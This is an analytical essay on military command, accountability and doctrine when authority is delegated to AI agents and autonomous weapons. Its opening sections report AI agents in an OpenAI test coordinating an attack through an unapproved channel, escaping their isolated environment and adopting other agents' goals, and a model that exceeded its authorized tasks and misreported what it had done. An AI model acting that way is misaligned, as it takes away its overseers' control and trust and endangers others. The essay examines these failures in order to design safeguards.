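OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents also kept working because they wrongly believed the test required more than they had already found, so the extra effort did not raise their scores. A subordinate who misjudges what a superior wants can make the same mistake. Agents also adopted goals from other agents without consistently questioning them, which is a serious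 weakness in any formation whose machines pass tasks to each other.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the episode. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), likewise describes agents coordinating an attack over several days through a channel nobody had approved.

A later model had a similar fault. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Accurate disclosure matters because commanders can sometimes correct a subordinate who oversteps, but only if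 they know about it.

The same model had become better at finishing its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mission command depends on the same balance. A colonel wants a captain to look for a ford when the enemy has blown up the bridge, but not to seize a bridge that a neighbouring division needs.

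### What carries over to military systems

These events don't show how often a military system would exceed its authority. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards, the tasks called for breaking into software, and an internal research model did most of the damage. A drone that can only search, track, share targets and strike could still misjudge a target badly, but it has far fewer methods to choose from.

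The comparison is much closer for agents that do staff work. Suppose an officer tells an agent with access to the stock database to get fuel to a battalion by dawn. The agent finds that the only fuel within reach belongs to another brigade, and changes the allocation. No weapon has fired and the battalion gets its fuel, but the other brigade may be unable to move in the morning. Armed forces already use commercial language models, as the reports on Claude's work with Maven show, and staffs can't assume that a model will stop behaving as it does in civilian use.

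OpenAI's finding about impossible tasks also applies to how commanders write orders. The corridor order gives the drones acceptable ways to fail, because they can return under certain conditions and their authority ends at 07:00. An order to stop the tanks no matter what would give them no acceptable way to fail.

### Narrow tasks and rehearsed orders

Supporters of delegation can reply that, if the task is narrow enough, a commander only has to give the machine the part of the intent that bears on it. A system that defends a ship against missiles doesn't need to be told how the war should end. Narrowing the permitted actions also limits the use of forbidden means, most reliably when the machine has no access to the tools it would need. But this makes the machine less flexible, because it also rules out useful actions that nobody foresaw, such as finding a ford.

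A commander can also limit a machine's use to conditions that resemble its tests. Hepworth and colleagues would replace trust with confidence based on this practice. Payne's games suggest that those conditions should include the order's wording and deadline as well as the weather and terrain. Testers could give a machine the same mission with a three-hour deadline, a 20-minute deadline and no deadline, and compare what it does.

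A machine can make up for omissions in its orders by asking when it is unsure, but only if it has a working link and can detect its own uncertainty. If the software is 98% confident that a captured tank is an enemy one, it has no reason to ask. The order should therefore also list events that always require the machine to ask, however confident it is, such as people near a target or a vehicle driving towards friendly lines. GPT-6.1 Astra tends to proceed without checking back, which is a reason not to leave the decision to ask entirely to the model.

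Rehearsal comes closest to answering Payne. Before releasing the drones, the staff could test the corridor order in hundreds of simulated nights, varying the traffic, the jamming and the enemy's route. Software would flag the troubling strikes, such as the one beside the barn, and the commander would say which were acceptable. If people discover their preferences by facing choices, a simulation can present some of those choices while there is still time to rewrite the order.

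If an order produces a disastrous strike on one night in 100, simulating 300 nights gives about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a simulation contains only what its builders put in. If nobody thought of captured tanks, no run will include them, so the staff also needs someone whose job is to think up problems to add. A commander may also judge a strike differently at a desk than when soldiers are dying at the river.

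COA-GPT applies the method on a small scale, simulating a plan repeatedly once a person has approved it. Its speed suggests that a staff could revise and rerun a plan several times in an evening. But a scripted enemy won't look for gaps in an order, and Goecks and Waytowich want future simulations to capture enemy commanders' intentions and strategies.

Rehearsing more capable agents also carries the risk that they will escape the rehearsal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested in an environment that OpenAI had designed to isolate them. A staff that rehearses such agents has to keep them away from live weapons and networks with barriers that work even if the agents try to get past them.

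## Who answers for a decision made under delegated authority

Even a well-rehearsed order can lead a machine to kill people it should not have killed. Nobody can put the machine on trial, so an inquiry has to examine what the people involved knew, what they could have found out, and what they did before the strike.

### What the law asks of a commander

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but its basic rules also bind countries as customary law. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that limit civilian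 harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other two rules.

Lawyers apply these rules by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. A commander doesn't break the law merely because an attack turns out badly. But a commander who never tried to verify the target can't use ignorance as a defense, because commanders have a duty to verify targets.

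A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements before launch. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person activating the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. If jamming could prevent anyone from calling off the attack, the commander has to take precautions before launch, through the order, the tests and the reconnaissance.

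### A rule written for human subordinates

Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol set out command responsibility, which was meant for a different problem. Suppose a captain's soldiers are killing prisoners, and the colonel has reports of it but does nothing. The colonel is answerable, even though he didn't order or want the killings, because he should have known about them and had the power to stop and punish them.

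Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. A drone can't commit one, because a crime requires a guilty mind. Grounding a drone may prevent another bad strike, but it doesn't punish anyone.

A prosecutor can still charge the colonel for his own conduct in launching the attack, but this is usually harder because the prosecutor has to show that the colonel intended to hit civilians or knew the harm would be excessive. The difference matters most when a commander is careless. A colonel who ignores warnings about a brutal captain can be criminally responsible for the captain's crimes because he should have known about them. If he ignores similar warnings about a drone, no subordinate has committed a crime he can be held responsible for, and his carelessness alone may not be enough to convict him of a war crime.

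Command responsibility still covers the people who work with the AI system, such as a staff officer who knowingly deletes schools from its map. Armed forces can also dismiss or discipline a careless commander without proving a war crime, and the state can owe compensation even if no one goes to prison.

### Three standards for human involvement

The law does not specify how closely a person must be involved in each attack, so governments have adopted their own wording. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the main versions. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British policy also promises meaningful human control, but through "context-appropriate human involvement".

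Australia did not join the 42 states, and it has published no doctrine choosing among the standards. The article uses a fictional strike to show why that matters. At 02:47 an Australian commander receives a targeting recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has never met the ally's intelligence staff, who spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice, and asks whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

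According to the article, all the standards rest on the same law but imply different procedures, training and audits. It doesn't explain those differences, but the wording suggests roughly the following for the strike at 02:47.

| Standard | Procedure | Training | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The commander must understand this target well enough to refuse it, and refuses if 90 seconds is too short | Practice in questioning and rejecting recommendations | Did the commander understand the strike and have the power to stop it? |
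| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The commander can exercise much of the judgement beforehand, by approving the system and the conditions for its use | Knowledge of what the system does and where it fails | Did the force test and approve the system, and use it as approved? |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | The force decides for each kind of operation who takes part and at what stage | Preparation for a particular role and setting | Can the force justify the involvement it chose for this setting? |

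The first standard gives the commander the clearest reason to say no. The other two are more flexible, but an inquiry would struggle to show that anyone had breached them, because the force itself decided what was "appropriate". The first has a similar weakness if nobody defines "meaningful".

According to the article, until Australia chooses a standard, its commanders in practice follow whichever one the ally has built into the targeting tool. An engineer in another country can therefore decide a question that Australian doctrine has left open.

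The article proposes draft procedures for units to try, rather than recommending that Australia adopt meaningful human control as its doctrine. The procedures include five questions for the legal officer, such as whether the evidence identifies a lawful target without relying on the AI, and whether Australian rules authorise the strike, whatever standard the ally uses. These are the right questions, but an officer with 30 seconds has only six seconds for each. The officer could answer them properly only if the staff had done most of the work before the recommendation arrived.

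### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Countries have spent more than a decade discussing a common standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed elements included a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. His summary did not include the word "meaningful". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), ruled out transferring responsibility to machines and called for a responsible chain of human command.

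Governments agreed on this language partly because they read it differently. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted.

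The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them.

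Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. A commander who deploys an AI system in 2027 will therefore work under existing law and national policy.

### Who could have known about the barn

In the earlier example of the corridor order, the brigade is withdrawing across the river and the families are sheltering in the barn. Jamming cuts the link at 04:40. At 06:50 a drone that has obeyed every limit destroys a tank beside the barn and kills 11 of the people inside.

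By then only 20 soldiers have yet to cross, and they need ten more minutes. The tank is 10 kilometres from the river, and at 30 km/h it would still be 5 kilometres away when the last soldier crossed, too far to threaten them. Suppose an inquiry concludes that destroying the tank brought almost no advantage and that the deaths were excessive.

When signing the order, the commander could not have known that this tank would pass this barn. But the commander knew the crossing schedule and the speed of a tank, and could have worked out from them that strikes at the far end of the valley would lose their value before dawn. The order could then have shortened the corridor in stages, which software can enforce without a link. The commander could also have estimated the general risk. If a week of drone video showed civilians near one in 20 vehicles on that road, the commander should have expected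 about two of the 40 strikes the order allowed to be near civilians. A reasonable commander would have asked for a rule about people close to a target, or had a good reason for doing without one.

The operator could have known only what the screen showed in the 40 minutes before the jamming. If it showed people going in and out of the barn at 04:20, the operator had 20 minutes to warn the commander or recall the drones. If it showed nothing, the operator had no reason to act before the jamming began at 04:40, and no way to act afterward. Investigators might be tempted to blame the operator anyway, as the last person to touch the controls.

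The tester could have known whether the drones could detect people under a roof at night. If the force asked only whether the drones could recognise tanks, whoever set the test is at fault. If the tester found that the drones could not detect people in those conditions and reported this clearly, the commander had a duty to take it into account. If an engineer changed the software afterwards, the report described an earlier version of the system. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons for legality, and the Cove article recommends that Australia review AI decision-support systems again whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model.

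The supplier knew nothing about the valley but may have known more than anyone about how the drones fail. If another army had told the company that the drones overlooked people in farm buildings, and the company hadn't passed this on, neither the tester nor the commander would have had its warning. The rules on attacks mainly address those who plan or decide on them, so the company would be more likely to face a claim for damages than a war crimes trial.

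### Whether responsibility falls on nobody

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that cases like this leave an accountability gap, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. The commander did not foresee the barn, the operator had no link, the tester tested what the force had asked for, and the supplier took no part in the attack. The drone cannot bear guilt, so if all four acted reasonably, nobody answers for the 11 deaths.

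*Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots delivered at the UN talks, concludes that responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

The opposing view is that responsibility rests with whoever approved the limits. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, Filler argues that a commander who authorises a machine to attack certain targets within set bounds has delegated execution but kept the responsibility. He writes that weapons have never needed intentions of their own, because the legal test is whether the commander could reasonably foresee their effects. If nobody can predict what a machine will do in a given setting, the commander is not allowed to use it there. The gap in responsibility then results from an institution's choice, deliberate or negligent, to use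 a machine its officers don't understand.

Filler compares this to a ship's captain who is asleep when the crew causes a collision. The Navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her, but she does not necessarily go to prison. His reply works well for responsibility within the armed forces, where a commander can answer for a result without personal guilt. It works less well for criminal punishment, since a court would still need proof of what the commander knew or intended.

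Some civilian deaths in ordinary war are also nobody's fault, because a careful commander can make a reasonable mistake. The more troubling case is a force that divides the work so that each person has too little of the warning to act on. At the barn, the tester might know about roofs, the intelligence staff about refugees and the planner about the crossing schedule. Filler's reply requires one named person to receive all three pieces of information before approving the limits. That person must also be senior enough to refuse, because Filler warns that leaders can claim ignorance to shift accountability onto their subordinates.

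Like Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer, Filler holds commanders responsible for refusing to use a machine that would probably have killed fewer civilians.

### The records an inquiry would need

An inquiry needs records to decide between these accounts of the barn. The Cove article proposes that an operator read out each recommendation with its confidence score, the model's identity and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item. After the strike, the unit would record the same details along with the checks it made. That is suitable for a recommendation a person approves on the spot, but a machine released hours earlier requires a longer list of details to record.

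| Record | What it would show about the barn |
|---|---|
| The signed order, earlier drafts and the name of everyone who approved it | Whether anyone suggested shortening the corridor, and who decided against it |
| The intelligence the staff held at the time of signing | Whether anyone had reported families on the move |
| Software version, test report and later changes | Whether the force had tested the version that flew |
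| Sensor recordings, with the drone's classifications and confidence scores | Whether the families were visible, and why the drone attacked |
| Times when the link worked, and all messages sent | When the operator lost the power to intervene |
| What the operator's screen showed, and for how long | Whether the operator had reason to object |
| Advice from the legal officer and any second officer | What doubts they raised, and how the commander answered |
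| The supplier's warnings and fault reports | What the company knew and whom it told |

The sensor recordings are the hardest records to keep. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, and under jamming it can't transmit a copy to headquarters. Other drones in the formation would have to store a copy and bring it back. An ally that supplies the model may also hold the test reports and data sources, so the commander's government needs an agreement on access before the operation.

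The ICRC (August 2026) linked the traceability and explainability requirements in the UN experts' draft to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Filler thinks software can leave a better record than people do, because it can log which factors went into a decision and which options were rejected. But he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct a decision, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it and which even perfect logs don't guarantee.

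### Whether a supplier may forbid a use

A supplier may try to keep its product out of certain decisions. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it considered unsafe. The Pentagon answered that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. When talks failed, the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to keep Claude out of contractors' defence work.

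Two courts have since each ruled on one of the designations, with different results. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her order still leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. In dissent, Judge Karen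 Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The judges disagreed partly about how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. It was enough for the majority that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

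Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). A search found no decision on the request.

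Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also exclude "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He described much broader limits than the two restrictions in Mondaq's account. A ban on battlefield management would affect far more of a headquarters' work than a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

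Neither ruling takes away a supplier's right to refuse a use, but after the September decision, a supplier that refuses risks losing other defence business too.

For a commander, a restriction trained into a model is a preset limit that someone else chose. The Pentagon reasonably argues that the people who answer for an operation should decide what its tools may do, and a model that refuses a task during a battle could get people killed. But a supplier's judgment that a use is unsafe is also a warning that a reasonable commander would want. If the force switches to another company's model and a strike goes wrong, investigators could ask whether anyone had checked that the replacement was safer.

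## What would change in headquarters and doctrine

Checking a replacement model, keeping its records and writing preset limits are staff work, but armies designed their staffs long before these tasks existed. Western headquarters still divide the staff into numbered sections. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations, 4 logistics, 5 plans and 6 communications, and larger headquarters have more. The arrangement dates from Napoleon's staff, and the Prussians later refined it.

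Some officers and researchers want to rebuild the staff around AI agents so that fewer people can plan much faster. Others expect AI to add to the work of command, because someone has to set the machines' goals and manage their data.

### Three staffs built around agents

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a CSIS report, contains the most detailed plan for rebuilding headquarters staffs. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that staffs have swollen as they took on new kinds of information, that their sections work too much in isolation, and that planning therefore lags behind events. Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. In the Defense One article *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen cites the static Russian command posts that became targets in Ukraine.

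The report compares three designs, each based on a different sociologist's work. Suppose a commander has to hold a ridge behind a river.

In the Networked Staff, the staff keeps its sections, but each has fewer people and its own agent. A few intelligence officers and their agent work out the enemy's likely routes. The result goes straight to the artillery agent, which picks places to shell and checks that there is enough ammunition. Officers review what the agents produce before the commander sees it. If the link between the two agents breaks, the artillery plan stops being updated.

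The Relational Staff has fewer people. Clusters of agents, each covering every staff function, write complete rival plans within seconds. One cluster might plan a defence along a river and another a surprise bombardment before the enemy arrives. A person called a "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses one. This design depends heavily on the switcher's experience. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to target such people through jamming, deception, blackmail or assassination.

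In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works with a planning agent to draft the defence. Other agents test the draft against supplies, the state of the units and the enemy's likely approach, and send back corrections. The plan is never final, and the commander steers it as it changes. But the commander may struggle to trace why it changed, and agents waiting for one another's updates can slow the process down.

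To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini access to more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. They asked the models to work out each design, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and a landing. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers each then discussed the results. The models also scored the designs.

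| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| All three, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer conclude that the Adaptive Staff is the best design, but their test is weak evidence for this. No officers ran any of these staffs. Instead, language models scored descriptions that language models had helped to write. Each design received 90 scores, and the differences between the designs are statistically significant, which means the three models rated the Adaptive Staff higher fairly consistently. Repeated scores from the same models don't add evidence about how a headquarters would perform.

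The test also left out the existing staff structure. One of the report's findings is that smaller staffs produced more usable options faster than larger traditional ones, but the scores compare only the three new designs with each other.

The published figures have smaller problems too. The Adaptive Staff's published average is 4.39, but its scores in the three scenarios average 4.23 if each scenario counts equally. It still comes first overall, but the Relational Staff beat it in the landing scenario, though Jensen wrote in Defense One that the Adaptive Staff outperformed the alternatives "in each case".

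Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for their study. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan software the two used. They call the results illustrative, however, and their first recommendation is several years of wargames to compare staff designs.

The scores matter less than their concession that a staff that relies on human switchers may be safer early in a blockade, when the rules are unclear and a local clash could start a war. They cite the Soviet submarine commanders whose restraint helped prevent escalation in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A force might therefore want a slower staff in a crisis than in the war that could follow, and it would have to train for both.

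### Algorithms that carry the commander's intent

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), a paper for the think tank SCSP, retired US Air Force general Clint Hinote proposes "command algorithms" that a commander trains before a war. The commander and staff would run thousands of simulated battles and adjust the software until its choices matched what the commander wants. When fighting started, they would send copies to every subordinate headquarters. A headquarters that lost contact would then have a far more detailed guide to the commander's wishes than a written order.

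Hinote proposes a provisional division of labour. People would decide whether to go to war, whether to use lethal force and under what rules, and when to stop early. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. People and machines would choose the strategy together.

Subordinate officers would also have a new job, which Hinote calls being "inside the loop". They would watch for software that departs from the commander's intent and correct it without stopping it. His example is a defence of Taiwan in which the main headquarters is cut off and two subordinate headquarters each believe they are now in charge. Both tell the same unit to fire. The unit's software rejects the conflicting requests, which alerts both headquarters to the mistake.

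That error is easy to notice. Hinote also imagines a less obvious one, in which an algorithm uses up its best missiles too quickly because it miscalculates their chance of success. Officers could catch this only if they knew how many missiles their commander would be willing to spend by the third day. Hinote accepts that they would need to understand the commander's intent in much finer detail than they do now. His software would save the commander work during the battle but add a great deal of work beforehand for the commander and everyone below.

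He also warns against treating the algorithms like an autopilot that officers can simply switch off, because going back to human-only command would slow the force down. But officers who don't understand a fault can't fix it by adjusting the algorithms, so switching them off may be the only correction they can make. A headquarters would have to practise working without the algorithms to keep that option open.

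### Why cheap prediction could make judgement scarcer

By contrast, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay use economics to argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes human judgement in war more important.

They treat machine learning as prediction, by which they mean using available data to fill in missing information. A forecast of next week's fuel use is a prediction, and so is the label "tank" on a shape in a photograph. A decision also needs data to predict from, someone to judge what each outcome is worth, and the means to act.

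As software makes prediction easier, the data and judgement used with it become more valuable, just as cheaper flights increase demand for hotels. An officer whose software finds 200 possible targets instead of two has to decide which of them are worth striking at all.

How far a force can automate depends on the quality of its data and on how hard the judgement is. If the data are good and everyone agrees on the goal, as in much routine supply work, a machine can take over. If the data are good but the goal is disputed, people and machines should work together. If the data are poor and the goal is disputed, people have to decide. The most dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay call premature automation. Patriot in 2003 fits that description, because its crews knew what they wanted to shoot down but the system's classifications were unreliable.

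Lindsay developed the argument further on his own in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, published by the Texas National Security Review. Businesses get good results from AI partly because they work within stable institutions, with shared standards, enforceable contracts and customers who behave predictably. War destroys that stability, and an enemy will attack whatever remains. An armed force that wants AI to work therefore has to create some of the stability itself, by standardising data, maintaining networks and deciding who may change what. This work takes people, so a headquarters could automate a great deal and still become more complicated.

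The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Judgement could become more valuable without a force needing more officers to exercise it, and Jensen and Strohmeyer want fewer officers with better training. The two sides mainly disagree about how much hidden work the agents will create. Nobody has measured this by counting everyone who keeps an AI-assisted headquarters running, including contractors and data engineers in other buildings.

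Hinote's algorithms are a more direct challenge to Goldfarb and Lindsay, because they predict the commander's judgement. Software trained on 5,000 choices a general made in simulations may predict the next one quite well, but only while the general's priorities stay the same. Kenneth Payne's objection to fixing intent in advance therefore applies here too.

### What happened in two exercises

Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf watched officers use the language model GPT-4o, running on Scale AI's Donovan, in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025.

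The first took place on 1 July, when Army strategists on a basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's initial one, but that both the students and the model ignored Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed this and said students had been forgetting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news.

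On 18 July a team on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged the team from using the model at the start, because earlier experiments had gone badly. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked the model for solutions. The model's plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players took 30 minutes to realise this, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

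They argue that in the Pacific game, an early answer anchored the team, which kept working from a bad plan when it could have started again. In the cyberattack exercise, they argue, the model failed at abductive reasoning, or forming a plausible explanation or idea that no earlier case supplies. They say the way language models work prevents them from doing this.

The lesson about anchoring is the stronger one. It matches the research on automation bias, and is another reason for people to commit to their own view before they see the machine's output. The claim about abductive reasoning goes well beyond the evidence. Public writing about China certainly covers Taiwan, so a model trained on it could have left Taiwan out because of how the students framed their questions. The students also missed Taiwan, even though they can reason abductively, so the omission doesn't show that the model can't.

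GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the article appeared, and Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal. Still, the exercises had real officers use a working system, which the comparison of the three staff designs did not. The failure was in a routine staff task, checking the plan against the available resources, and a smaller staff would have fewer people to do it.

### The Air Force's planning contests

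The best results for AI in staff work come from a series of US Air Force experiments that began in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week experiment in April in which operators worked with industry and Air Force programmers to build small programs for managing an air battle.

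In the second, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people working without it, according to the official release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the release's enthusiastic tone with a more measured assessment an official gave a few days later. Hallucinations are outputs a model has made up.

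The third experiment, in Las Vegas in the autumn, compared the quality of plans as well. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) reports that seven teams brought AI tools, six from industry and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory. The human planners were American, Canadian and British. According to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026), the problems they faced included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base, investigating unusual signals and defending a disabled ship.

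Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the AI tools made recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid. A tool that was 90% faster would take two minutes to produce a plan that took a human team 20.

Both figures describe the best performers, so a commander who buys one of the other tools may get much less than the 90% gain. The Air Force, which ran the experiment and wants the technology, also judged the plans. Nobody tested the plans against an opponent, so "valid" means the evaluators thought they were workable.

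The contest may have favored the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that the scenario combined several services and domains in a way that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. Planners who had rehearsed such problems for a month would have competed better with the tools. But staffs also face problems in war that they haven't rehearsed, so the ability to handle them still has some value.

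DASH therefore shows that software can draft usable tactical plans very quickly, as COA-GPT had already suggested on a smaller scale. It doesn't show that a headquarters makes better decisions with them. Suppose a staff that used to offer its commander three options now has 30 times as many, or 90. If 97% are valid, two or three are not, and reading all 90 at five minutes each would take seven and a half hours. The commander will read a handful, so the software or a junior officer has to choose which. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect this, because the software has made it much easier to draft plans but not to choose among them.

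A better trial would give the same problem to staffs with and without AI agents. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls for such comparisons in every major American wargame that uses AI. The company sells AI agents, but the proposal is sound, and the comparisons could easily produce results unfavorable to the company. The evaluators shouldn't know which staff wrote which plan, both staffs should face a live opponent, and the organizers should cut the network halfway through.

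### When the software gives the orders

In the "centaur" teams that Robert Work promoted, a person directs the machine. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke think ground warfare is heading toward teams in which a machine directs people, who do the physical work. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), their paper in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, names these teams after the creature of Greek myth with a man's body and a bull's head.

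One argument is that an army that automates whatever it can will automate much of its headquarters before its infantry, because software is improving quickly at planning, allocating and predicting, while robots still struggle with stairs, mud, rubble and doors. If the software's plans also win more often, or lead to fewer deaths, commanders will find it hard to justify ignoring them.

Parts of this already appear in proposals that keep people in command. In Hinote's Taiwan example, software on the launcher units writes the movement plans that put them in position to fire. A crew that follows such a plan to a position is under the software's direction for the next hour, even if a general approved the system months ago. The same could happen in the Relational Staff, where one person chooses among machine-written plans, if that person gets tired and takes the top one.

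Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional scenario in which a lieutenant colonel named Rostova faces a possible drone attack over the Baltic states. The software recommends firing, displays a warning that waiting for confirmation increases the risk, drafts the strike orders unprompted, and starts a 60-second countdown. Rostova has full authority to refuse, but everything on her screen encourages her to approve the strike.

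A force could look for this in its own headquarters by recording how often officers change a machine's plan and asking them to explain the plan's purpose without looking at the screen. Wilcox and Metcalf propose that the person who briefs a plan must "own" it, and that staff who stop understanding the plan should work without the machine until they do. That rule is reasonable when staff have several days to plan a campaign, but Rostova has only a minute.

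Mission command works only if subordinates know the purpose of their orders. Any AI tool that issues tasks should therefore have to give the reason for each one, in words an officer has approved. This applies even when the software's plan is good and soldiers would follow it without knowing the reasons, as they always have.

### What has appeared since March 2026

A staff can rewrite its own procedures, but units that have never worked together need shared doctrine. Suppose one brigade's drones return when they lose contact with their operators, while a neighboring brigade's drones continue to strike. If jamming affects both, soldiers from the first brigade who move forward to fill the gap left by their drones could be attacked by the second brigade's. Shared doctrine would give both brigades the same rule before they deployed.

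Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026 that the United States had no joint doctrine (doctrine that applies to all the services) for autonomous formations, and that no major command was assigned to write one. The Pentagon has since produced several documents that touch on the subject.

In April the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document says that people initiate actions now, but that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

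The chapter describes a direction but gives commanders no procedures for an autonomous formation. Because the Pentagon hasn't published the document, allies, suppliers and most outside experts can't check it. "Human monitoring" also puts people on the loop, a supervisory role in which people have a poor record.

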